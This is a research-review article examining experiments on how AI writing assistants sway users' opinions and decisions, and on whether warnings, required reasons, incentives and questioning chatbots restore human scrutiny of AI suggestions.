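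People also choose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accept none may differ from the rest from the start. In the 2023 experiment, about one person in four accepted nothing, and people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. The people who accepted nothing in the standardised-testing experiment therefore probably started further from the AI's position than the average participant, which would hide part of their shift when researchers compare them with the whole control group. But some may have supported testing so strongly that they had plenty to write without help, which would exaggerate the shift.

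The second experiment collected people's earlier answers, which avoids the problem by allowing each person's later answers to be compared with their own earlier ones. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the change appeared across all the topics, including among people who used none of the AI's text.

### Warnings before and after writing

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the change in opinion. This surprised Williams-Ceci, one of the researchers, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

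How much this result matters depends on how the warnings were worded. Dolan reports that they explicitly stated the tool was biased, while Science News compares them to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. People see such notices every day and can easily ignore them. It would be more surprising if people had read that the assistant favoured one side and were still influenced just as much.

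If the warnings were explicit, they are evidence against two of the possible explanations. People who had mistaken one-sided arguments for a balanced selection should have corrected for the bias once they knew about it. People who felt uncomfortable about their essay could have blamed a biased assistant, which should have reduced any need to change their opinion. Neither prediction is certain, because people may not know how much to correct for a bias, and an argument from a biased source can still be a good one.

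The availability explanation more easily explains why the warnings failed, since knowing that an argument came from a biased assistant doesn't remove it from memory. Self-perception could also still operate after a warning if people regard the essay as their own work. On the present evidence, the most plausible account combines the two. In this account, the assistant brings one side's arguments to mind, and people then develop some of them in text they regard as their own. The failed warnings are also some evidence that participants weren't merely trying to please the researchers, since someone who learns that an assistant is biased might well guess that the researchers want to see resistance.

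Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear in the moment, alongside the suggestions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested something similar with 669 people, who wrote political paragraphs and were then given an AI version to edit. Some had to acknowledge a notice before editing and again before choosing which version they preferred. One such notice said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. People who saw a notice edited the AI's text no more often than those who didn't, and were just as likely to prefer it. The researchers did not test whether the notices kept people's opinions from changing.

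As a precaution, Naaman writes down some thoughts before asking an AI for help. Stating an opinion beforehand may not be enough, because everyone in the second experiment had done so weeks earlier and many still changed their views. But they had only chosen a number on a scale, which takes much less thought than writing out reasons, and they may have forgotten the number by the time they wrote. A direct test would be to have some participants list their arguments immediately before the assistant appears.

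### Slanted assistants and ordinary ones

The assistants in these opinion experiments were much more one-sided than most products are meant to be. In the 2023 experiment, judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out whether such influence was possible at all. Their two assistants also moved opinions in opposite directions, so the results can't be due simply to writing with help.

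An AI assistant's slant can also affect what people write about others. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. They measured the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent, ambitious or successful. Without AI, this share was about 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap was 24 points with an assistant instructed to follow gender stereotypes and 3 points with one instructed to avoid them. An assistant instructed to avoid stereotypes may therefore make writing less slanted than it would be without AI. The researchers did not measure whether the students' beliefs about men and women changed.

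An assistant without a hidden political goal can still change the position a text expresses. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on their rating of the proposal, their notes or their full text. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

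Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when the writers had used AI. An instruction to preserve the writer's position did not fix this. The models here made people on each side sound further from the middle, rather than pushing everyone towards one side.

If people infer their opinions from their own text, regular use of such tools might make them more extreme or more certain of what they already think. That is a guess, because Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appeared to readers, not what the writers believed afterwards. They also found that the more the AI distorted how writers came across, the more persuasive its text was to a separate group of readers, so ordinary assistants could affect other people's beliefs.

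### From opinions to decisions

Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 people's minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The argument is that a small shift adds up when millions of people use the same model. But people don't always act on the opinions they report, and these experiments did not measure votes.

In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (2026), Liu, Lee and Bai tested whether suggestions affect decisions as well as impressions. They had 672 people read two equally strong CVs for a financial analyst job, one from "Jennifer" and one from "John", and write an evaluation of each with an autocomplete assistant. For Jennifer, the assistant suggested words about competence (such as "confident"), words about warmth (such as "friendly") or neutral words. For John, the suggestions were always neutral.

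The suggestions changed how people described Jennifer. Those who got the competence words rated her as less warm than the control group did, and those who got the warmth words rated her as warmer. Most effects on her perceived competence were too small to distinguish from chance. The differences in hiring were also too small: 44% chose Jennifer after the competence words, 41% after the neutral words and 39% after the warmth words.

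Liu and colleagues report that the competence words eliminated a gap in the salaries people proposed. In the control group, people offered John an average of $984 more than Jennifer. After the competence words, the difference was $356, which was no longer statistically significant, though a gap may still exist. The warmth words also narrowed the gap, to $671, although they should have widened it if describing Jennifer as competent was what helped her. The effect on salaries is therefore uncertain.

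Even the change in impressions may not be a change in belief. Participants could no longer see the CVs when they rated the candidates, but their own evaluations were at the top of the page. A participant might have rated Jennifer as warm because they had described her that way in the evaluation, without having formed that impression independently. Self-perception theory predicts something similar, but the participant may only have been rereading what they wrote. Repeating the study with the evaluations hidden during the ratings would show whether the impressions lasted without them.

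Other work suggests that decisions can shift. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased language models influenced both people's opinions and how they allocated resources. The effect may depend on how much room a decision leaves for small changes. Someone dividing a budget can move a little money after a slight change of opinion, but the same slight change may not be enough to make someone choose a different candidate.

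### How long the change might last

Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions in the same session as the writing, as did Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change they had caused was probably temporary, and no greater than the ordinary effect of advertising. They also noted that their participants used the assistant once, while people may use a real product every day. Repeated small influences might add up, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions.

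How long a change in opinion lasts would also help explain it. If arguments influence people only while they come easily to mind, opinions should drift back as the arguments become harder to recall. But if people have come to see the AI's position as their own, the change could last even after they forget the essay. The change might also grow if they repeat the position to friends.

Most of the evidence also comes from paid participants who wrote about a topic the researchers assigned. People who choose their own topic may know more about it and be harder to influence, or they may write more, see more suggestions and be influenced more.

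To test how long the effect lasts, a follow-up could use the design of the second experiment and measure opinions weeks before the writing task, immediately after it, and again a month or two later. Jakesch and colleagues later explained their experiment to participants and gave them a balanced overview of the arguments about social media. This was responsible, but it could undo the effect, so the follow-up would have to postpone the explanation until after the last survey. It would also need a control group that writes without AI and answers the same surveys, because opinions on fracking or the death penalty can change with the news.

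## Whether warnings, explanations and required reasons restore scrutiny

Warnings did not stop writers from drifting towards a slanted assistant's opinions. They may work better against plain mistakes, which people can sometimes check for themselves. Designers can also add something to a suggestion, such as a delay, an explanation, a question or a box where the user must give a reason.

Warnings, explanations and required reasons can each reduce over-reliance simply by making people accept fewer suggestions, but people then lose good suggestions along with the bad. A useful safeguard helps people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

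### The first cognitive forcing functions for AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought cognitive forcing functions into research on AI assistance with *To Trust or to Think*. These are steps, such as checklists, that interrupt decisions people might otherwise make automatically, and they were already used in medicine and aviation. The researchers tested three designs, in which people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, had to wait for the AI's answer, or saw it only if they asked for it.

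In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. People who dislike a safeguard can switch it off or use a different assistant.

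The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't. This makes sense, because all three give people a chance to think but no guidance on what to look for, and none requires an explanation.

### Why explanations often fail to help

Designers add explanations so that people can judge whether the AI's reasoning holds up. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe mixed results, with explanations helping in some studies and making people rely on the AI even more in others. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

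One reason explanations may not restore scrutiny is that they normally support the suggestion whether it is right or wrong. If an AI system misclassifies inflamed cells as tumour cells and cites a high count of large, dark nuclei, the pathologist gets only the same mistake in more detail. Explanations help people catch errors only if those for wrong answers tend to be less convincing than those for right ones. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave short, confident explanations for both right and wrong answers.

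Ghosh and colleagues point out that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If the AI's output is already long, an explanation adds more to read. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestions were correct.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer quick to check, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks. Ghosh and colleagues report that two kinds of explanation that leave the reader some work to do have also reduced it. A partial explanation withholds some of the AI's reasoning, and a contrastive explanation shows why the AI's output was one option rather than a plausible alternative.

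### Having to write a reason

Another approach is to make people explain their own decisions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it, four sound and four deliberately flawed.

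The flawed suggestions imitated mistakes that language models make. One supported the student's hypothesis with an invented or misapplied theory and fictitious references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, interpreted possible results illogically, or advised putting the hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a short proposal. All the students saw a note that AI-generated content can contain mistakes.

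In the main comparison, 65 students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 0.9 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
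| Median time, other students | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions, and this held for each of the four flaws. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, though that difference could be due to chance. They judged an average of 5.8 of the eight suggestions correctly, compared with 4.6 for the other students. So they had become better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just more suspicious of all of them.

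Making students decide on each suggestion separately barely changed how many accepted all eight. In a third group of 62, students could accept everything with a single choice, as in many commercial tools, and 32% did so. Among those who had to decide one by one without giving reasons, 31% accepted everything. When students also had to give reasons, the share was 16%, although the difference from 31% just missed statistical significance.

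Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often wrote something vague, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, for instance that more evidence is always good, without looking at the evidence offered.

Some students also rejected flawed suggestions for poor reasons. The most common objection to the invented theory was that it contradicted the student's argument or had nothing to do with it. Of the 24 students who said this, 18 gave no other reason, so they might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true. One of them had tried to verify it and thought even the journal's name sounded made up.

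It is therefore unclear why the requirement worked. Writing reasons takes time, and students may have used that time to read the suggestions again. The request for a reason may also have hinted that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues think a hint is unlikely to explain everything, because students didn't become more reluctant to accept sound suggestions. But a hint could have made them read more carefully without making them reject more suggestions overall. To separate these explanations, another group would have to write something equally long that didn't involve judging the suggestions.

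The researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better. They also warn that the acceptance rates are a poor guide to everyday use, where far fewer than half of an AI's suggestions are flawed.

### Questions about an AI's plan

The shallow reasons suggest that people might do better with a more specific question to answer. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, and the draft followed the plan.

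One group answered questions about assumptions by picking a step in the plan and saying what the AI must have assumed in proposing it, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. A second group answered "what if" questions by picking the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

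According to the abstract, the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In the results, people who answered them missed significantly fewer errors than those who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. So the assumption questions may have helped, the what-if questions may have distracted people, or both.

The paper also includes a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. It gives the following accuracy for each group:

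| Questions about the plan | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% |
| Assumptions and what-if | 42% |
| None | 52% |
| What-if | 58% |

The model reverses the raw results, although Ghosh and colleagues call the two consistent. In the raw results, the assumptions group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least. People also did worse on tasks with errors in them, whereas in the model they did better on those tasks. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the percentages are for wrong judgements.

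If the coding is backwards, the model might support the abstract's claim better than the raw results do, since one test of the assumptions group against the control group has a p-value of 0.002. But the paper elsewhere gives a p-value of 0.33 for what appears to be the same comparison. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is not good evidence that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing.

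The comparison between the two kinds of question has another weakness. GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions separately for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. The assumption questions therefore gave people some information about the plan, which could explain that group's advantage over the what-if group even if thinking about assumptions is no more effective. The control group also had good reason to look closely, because everyone had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well. A question might make more difference to someone who would otherwise continue without checking the plan.

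People's opinions of the questions were a poor guide to how well the questions worked. They rated the combination of assumption and what-if questions as the most helpful, but it did not significantly improve on having no questions. According to the abstract, people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but those two ratings did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumption questions and four the what-if questions.

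### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

A safeguard can backfire if people can avoid the extra work by accepting the suggestion. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Everyone could accept a figure with one click. Half of the participants could also reject a figure with one click, but the other half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

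An employer might naturally ask people to correct the errors they find, since a correction is more useful than a complaint. But people who had to supply corrections marked fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more errors and raised fewer false alarms about correct figures. The abstract of the version published in 2026, also titled *Bias in the Loop*, mentions the accepted errors but not the reduction in false alarms.

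Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a regression that controlled for age, attitudes and other factors found no difference. So the requirement made people more likely to accept both right and wrong figures, without making them noticeably worse at telling the two apart.

Whether that is harmful depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. If most had been right and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have risen, because the drop in false alarms would have outweighed the extra missed errors. But a missed error stays in the data, while a false alarm only wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

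In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. If only rejections had required a reason, accepting everything would have been the easiest way to finish. The two tasks are very different, but together the results suggest that if a tool adds work, it should add at least as much to accepting a suggestion as to rejecting it. Many writing tools instead make accepting easier. As Tao and colleagues point out, they list many changes and let users accept all of them at once, while choosing among them takes a separate decision for each.

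Beck and colleagues also compared participants by their attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier. Those with more negative views missed fewer errors, raised more false alarms and were more accurate overall. Their higher accuracy may not hold elsewhere, because suspicion helps when most suggestions are wrong. With an AI that is usually right, the same people might reject too many correct suggestions.

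### Paying people to answer for themselves

Beck and colleagues promised half of their participants a bonus of 75 pence if they finished among the most accurate 10%. Such a bonus might help if people accept suggestions to save effort, but it had no clear effect. Perhaps few of them expected to win, or they were already doing their best.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that the problem lies in what people are paid for. A right answer usually earns the same whether someone worked it out or copied it from the AI. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

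AI's chance of being right ≥ person's own chance − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and a person would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort of answering. The last term is then 1/6, so the person should accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. A bonus for right answers that people work out themselves can cancel this effect. The bonus must equal the amount the person would pay to avoid the effort, divided by their chance of being right, so someone who is right 80% of the time would need 1.25 pence.

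The researchers tested two such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. With ordinary pay, each right answer earned 6 pence. With either bonus, a right answer earned 3 pence, plus extra if the person had chosen it themselves. The flat bonus added 3 pence on any picture, while the targeted bonus added 6 pence, but only on pictures where the AI had low confidence.

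| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accepted it where the AI did better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted it where people did better than the AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The overall rates give some participants more weight than others, so they are not simple averages of the rows below them.

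The flat bonus cut acceptance by 44 points where the AI was the better judge, but by only 7 points where people were better. The model explains why the bonus also deterred people from accepting good advice. Someone who is right 80% of the time and values the effort at 1 penny gains an average of 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 pence by answering independently. Accepting the AI's answer earns at most 3 pence, so following even a perfect AI would leave that person worse off.

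Many people got round the scheme by choosing to answer for themselves and then giving the AI's answer anyway. This happened 45% of the time with the flat bonus, compared with 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with ordinary pay. Some of them will have reached the same answer on their own, but several said they did it for the money. The fall in acceptance from 51% to 13% therefore overstates how much the bonus increased independent thinking.

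Holstein and colleagues report that the flat bonus significantly lowered accuracy and the targeted bonus significantly raised it. But each difference is a tenth of a standard deviation or less, which is normally impossible to tell from chance with only 60 people in each group. On pictures where people did better than the AI, accuracy was 50% with ordinary pay and 57% with the targeted bonus. This difference, a quarter of a standard deviation, is more promising but still uncertain with groups of this size.

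With the targeted bonus, though, people found the task more demanding and completed fewer pictures. Multiplying pictures completed by accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for ordinary pay. The scheme also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it may be wrong, because people get no bonus for questioning a high-confidence mistake.

### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

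Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to imagine they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each picture of a tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An AI recommended a diagnosis for 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells and right on the other 50. The students then diagnosed 25 more samples without the AI.

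Before starting, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The researchers looked at errors on the samples with 40% dark cells, divided into three blocks of five. The AI was present for the first two blocks and absent for the third. Students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, but only in the second block.

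The groups who read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly in any block, and in the second block the p-value was 0.997. This direct comparison doesn't support the abstract's claim that stressing the risk of error worked better than stressing accuracy.

Later experiments tested a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased. In the second experiment, with 198 participants, the warning made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. The third added a group who worked without AI throughout, and they made fewer errors than people who were warned but had the biased AI's help.

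Warnings are limited because people who know how often an AI is wrong still don't know which of its answers are wrong. The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, not far from the true figure of 17%. Yet in the second block they made the most errors. The main measure covered only samples the AI got wrong, so it can't show whether warned students also rejected more good advice.

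The warning in this experiment had some advantages over an ordinary notice, because it concerned the particular AI the students were about to use and they could find its mistakes by looking at the colours. Tao and colleagues showed all their students a note more like the ones in real products, and those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions.

### Criticisms and prompts during the work

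Warnings can also be specific to each suggestion. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested "provocations", short AI-written criticisms of an AI's own suggestions. They asked 24 people to shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. Half the participants also saw a criticism beside each criterion, for example that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

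Drosos and colleagues conclude from interviews and from what people said while working that provocations can prompt critical thinking. But provocations had no significant effect on how much the shortlists varied, how often people reflected aloud, or their overall scores for reflection and trust. Shortlists of charities overlapped less with provocations (median similarity 0.30 versus 0.47, where 1 means identical), but only six people in each group did this task, so the difference could be chance. A more unusual shortlist is also not necessarily a better one.

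Prompts can also direct users' attention to their own understanding. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, asked 40 students to use the AI search tool Perplexity to research how AI affects education. For half of them, a researcher watched the session and sent prompts at suitable moments. One prompt was, "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" These students received the prompts in addition to Perplexity's answers.

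Students who received prompts covered an average of 4.9 topics, compared with 2.6 for the others, and 80% pursued an idea with follow-up questions, compared with 50%. Differences in how many students engaged with the sources or added their own thoughts could be due to chance. The increase in topics may partly reflect students following instructions, since a prompt about missing perspectives is close to telling them to look for another topic. Nobody planted false answers, so the experiment can't show whether prompts help people notice them.

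Some students ignored the prompts that arrived while they were writing. One student, when prompted to summarise what they had learned, asked Perplexity for a summary.

### What scrutiny costs and who can provide it

Requiring written reasons was the only one of these safeguards that clearly helped students tell good suggestions from flawed ones. On average, students who had to give reasons accepted about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions. They also took longer. Excluding students who accepted everything, the median student spent almost three minutes more on the eight suggestions when reasons were required. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and students behaved the same way, avoiding one flawed suggestion would take about half an hour of extra work. That may be worthwhile to keep an invented reference out of a thesis, but not to avoid a clumsy sentence.

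Designers could reduce the effort required by asking for reasons only when a mistake would be serious, such as when a suggestion adds a fact or a source. Asking less often might also keep people from losing patience. In a single class, some students already gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. People who had to write reasons every day might soon settle on a few stock phrases and stop reading the suggestions, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

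Even people who are willing to look closely may not know enough to find the mistake. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that they needed to understand the reporting rules to see.

Tao and colleagues similarly noticed that some students recognised the invented theory as false because they already knew about theories of learning. The researchers worry that requiring reasons will mostly help well-prepared students, and so widen the gap between them and the rest. A student who has never heard of a theory can't check it by writing a sentence about it, and would get more help from a link to the cited article or from software that checks whether the article exists.

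## Whether questions lead to better thinking than suggestions

A question can prompt people to use what they already know, but it can't teach them anything new unless it includes some information. Researchers have compared questions with suggestions in political arguments, investment plans, school mathematics and choices about work. They have measured outcomes ranging from how many reasons people give to how well they score on an exam taken without AI, and questions do much better on some of these measures than on others.

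### Reasons and points of view

Park and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them which would matter more over the next five years, professional success or work-life balance. They excluded one person who seemed to have used a language model to write the answers and another who went off topic. The remaining 78 were in four groups of 19 or 20. The diary group wrote their thoughts in an empty box. The other three groups each talked to a different kind of chatbot, which only asked questions, only gave advice, or combined questions with some expert information (informed inquiry). Everyone spent at least five minutes on the task, and people with a chatbot had to exchange at least ten messages.

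Two raters counted the reasons in each text without knowing which group it came from. The texts averaged 2.7 reasons, and people in the informed-inquiry group gave significantly more than people in each of the other groups. The overall result was F(3, 72) = 13.25, where F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. Chance would produce an F that high in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The result also implies that the type of help accounted for about 36% of the variation in the number of reasons, after adjusting for how reflective people had rated themselves beforehand. The informed-inquiry group also revealed more about themselves than the advice group did.

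Neither questions alone nor advice alone clearly increased the number of reasons. Some people in the questions-only group felt that the questions "weren't really going anywhere". In the advice group, eight of the 20 complained that the messages were too long and overloaded with information, compared with three of the 19 in the informed-inquiry group. The advice chatbot tended to answer with a long numbered list and the informed-inquiry chatbot with a few sentences, so some of informed inquiry's advantage over advice may have come from its shorter messages.

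The experiment measured the number of reasons people gave and ended with the conversation, so it can't show whether anyone made a better decision. The raters also counted each practical step as a separate item, so someone who took up several of the chatbot's tips would seem to have reasoned more. This can't fully explain the result, because the advice chatbot offered plenty of tips and its users scored lower.

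Participants in all four groups gave similar ratings of how deeply they had thought, how many new insights they had gained and how aware they had become of their own values. Park and colleagues attributed this to people being poor judges of their own thinking. It could also mean that the extra reasons changed little for the people who gave them. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

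Park and colleagues then had 12 new raters compare the questions-only conversations with the informed-inquiry ones. The raters thought the informed-inquiry chatbot sounded slightly more interested in the answers, but they saw no difference in how much effort people put into answering (p = 0.63). Informed inquiry therefore seems more likely to have worked by giving people more information to think about than by making them try harder.

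In a larger experiment, described in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, Yamamoto (2024) had 300 people in Japan use a chatbot to form and write opinions on three topics each, such as a carbon tax or charging for ambulances. One version of the chatbot only answered their questions. Another added short summaries of what a supporter and an opponent thought. A third mentioned that supporters and opponents existed but didn't say what they thought. A fourth did the same and added links for asking about those opinions.

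People with the cliffhanger chatbot asked more questions and spent longer on the task than people with the plain one. They also tended to write longer opinions that covered more points of view. People who got the summaries put in about as much effort as those with the plain chatbot. Leaving something out therefore did more to keep people searching than telling them about both sides. However, people who asked more questions also got more answers, and their opinions may have been more varied because they had more material. Like Park and colleagues' count of reasons, the number of viewpoints in a text does not necessarily show how well it is argued.

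### Decisions made with the AI's help

An early experiment by Danry and colleagues had a clearer standard of success, because its 204 participants judged whether statements about divisive topics were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an explanation from the AI, and some got the relevant information as a question. People recognised flawed reasoning better with questions than with explanations or no help. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that people who got questions also wanted more information before making up their minds.

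This is good evidence that phrasing can matter, because the explanations and the questions both drew on the AI's assessment of the argument. But that assessment was always correct, so the experiment couldn't show how often a question based on a wrong assessment would make people doubt a sound argument. The gain was also in spotting flawed arguments. Because such leading questions hint at a flaw, part of that gain could come from people becoming more willing to reject any argument.

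Investment decisions are closer to the choices people make in life, since they have better and worse answers but no single right one. Reicherts and colleagues had 21 people build a portfolio of funds for an imaginary cautious investor, then revise it twice, using a different AI tool each time, in varied order. ExtendAI asked for their plan and reasons and inserted comments, while RecommendAI told them which funds to buy or sell.

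| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Countries added to the portfolio (average) | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 18 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 9 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Said it gave them new insights | 14 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Found it helpful | 15 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Would use something like it | 18 of 21 | 16 of 21 |

Reicherts and colleagues write in their abstract that ExtendAI led to "slightly better outcomes". Portfolios became more evenly spread across countries with ExtendAI, but slightly more evenly spread across industries with RecommendAI. Individual changes in the number of countries varied by four to six, so an average difference of 0.7 among 21 people could easily be due to chance. They did no significance tests and call the study exploratory.

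With ExtendAI, as many people were satisfied afterwards as had been confident beforehand, but with RecommendAI the number fell by half. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people had either relied too much on the recommendations or felt less responsible for the results and blamed the AI for bad ones. But the researchers had invented the price movements, and a sensible portfolio can lose money, so satisfaction afterwards is a poor guide to whether someone decided well.

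The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, tested this mistake and four others. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. A control group worked without AI. A second group could consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third had to message it at least once before answering. A fourth group had to message a chatbot instructed to ask questions that would help them reflect, without giving them the answer.

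Each task came in two versions that differed in a detail, and BIT measured how much the detail changed people's answers:

- **Sunk cost.** A club organiser has paid either $300 or $30, non-refundable, towards a hotel room when a library offers a better room free. The amount already spent should make no difference.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver takes a route on which 11% of drivers arrive late instead of one on which 15% do. The passenger either catches the flight or misses it, and the driver must choose a route for next time.
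- **Anchoring.** People estimate how many babies are born in the US each day after comparing the figure with 100 or 50,000, which they know to be random.
- **Decoy.** People choose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a dearer one that includes print. Half also see a print-only subscription at the higher price, which nobody has reason to buy.
- **Trolley problem.** People judge whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing someone off a bridge.

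The table shows the differences between the two versions, taken from BIT's regression tables. They are in percentage points, except for anchoring, which is the difference between the median estimates. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot, optional | Ordinary chatbot, required | Questioning chatbot, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
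| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring (births) | 23,600 | 9,600* | 800* | 19,600 |
| Decoy | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |
| Trolley problem | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56* |

The ordinary chatbot did best where it could give a good answer. In the anchoring task, telling people that about 9,900 babies are born each day almost eliminated the random number's effect. BIT's own summary puts the remaining difference at about 2,000, which is still a huge reduction. People had replaced the random number with an informative one. The questioning chatbot's instructions suggested asking, "What do you already know that might help you take the first step?", which is little use to someone who has no idea how many babies are born.

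The ordinary chatbot increased the effect of the decoy in the magazine subscription task, which was a print-only option. In BIT's tests, the chatbot described this option as a way to make the combined subscription look attractive, then called the combined subscription the most logical choice. When the print-only option was absent, it sometimes told people that the expensive subscription was a pricing trick, which pushed them towards the cheap one. The questioning chatbot also seems to have increased the decoy's effect, but by much less.

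The ordinary chatbot moved people a long way on four of the tasks, three times in a good direction and once in a bad one. The questioning chatbot moved them less each time. If this pattern holds more widely, an assistant that asks questions limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. For questions with right answers, which assistant people should prefer then depends mainly on how often the AI is right.

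The questioning chatbot had a clear effect compared with no AI only on the trolley problem. BIT suggests that it made people notice how similar the two cases are, and so judge them more consistently. But this is an improvement only if the cases are alike. BIT points out that a follower of Kant would say they are not, because pushing someone off a bridge uses that person as a means.

Uneven dropout makes all of these comparisons less certain. In the control group, 94% of those who started the experiment finished it, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those who had to use the questioning one. People who keep using a chatbot for ten minutes may differ from people who don't. BIT recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, and found that some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse.

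### Performance once the AI is gone

If chatbots that ask questions make people think more than chatbots that give answers, people who used the questioning kind should do better when they later work alone. BIT tested this by taking away the chatbots and setting two new problems, one about gym memberships with a decoy option and one about whether to see a badly reviewed film after paying for the ticket. The groups did not differ significantly on either problem. BIT therefore found no evidence that a few minutes with a questioning chatbot taught people to recognise a decoy or a sunk cost in a new setting, or that an ordinary chatbot made them worse at it.

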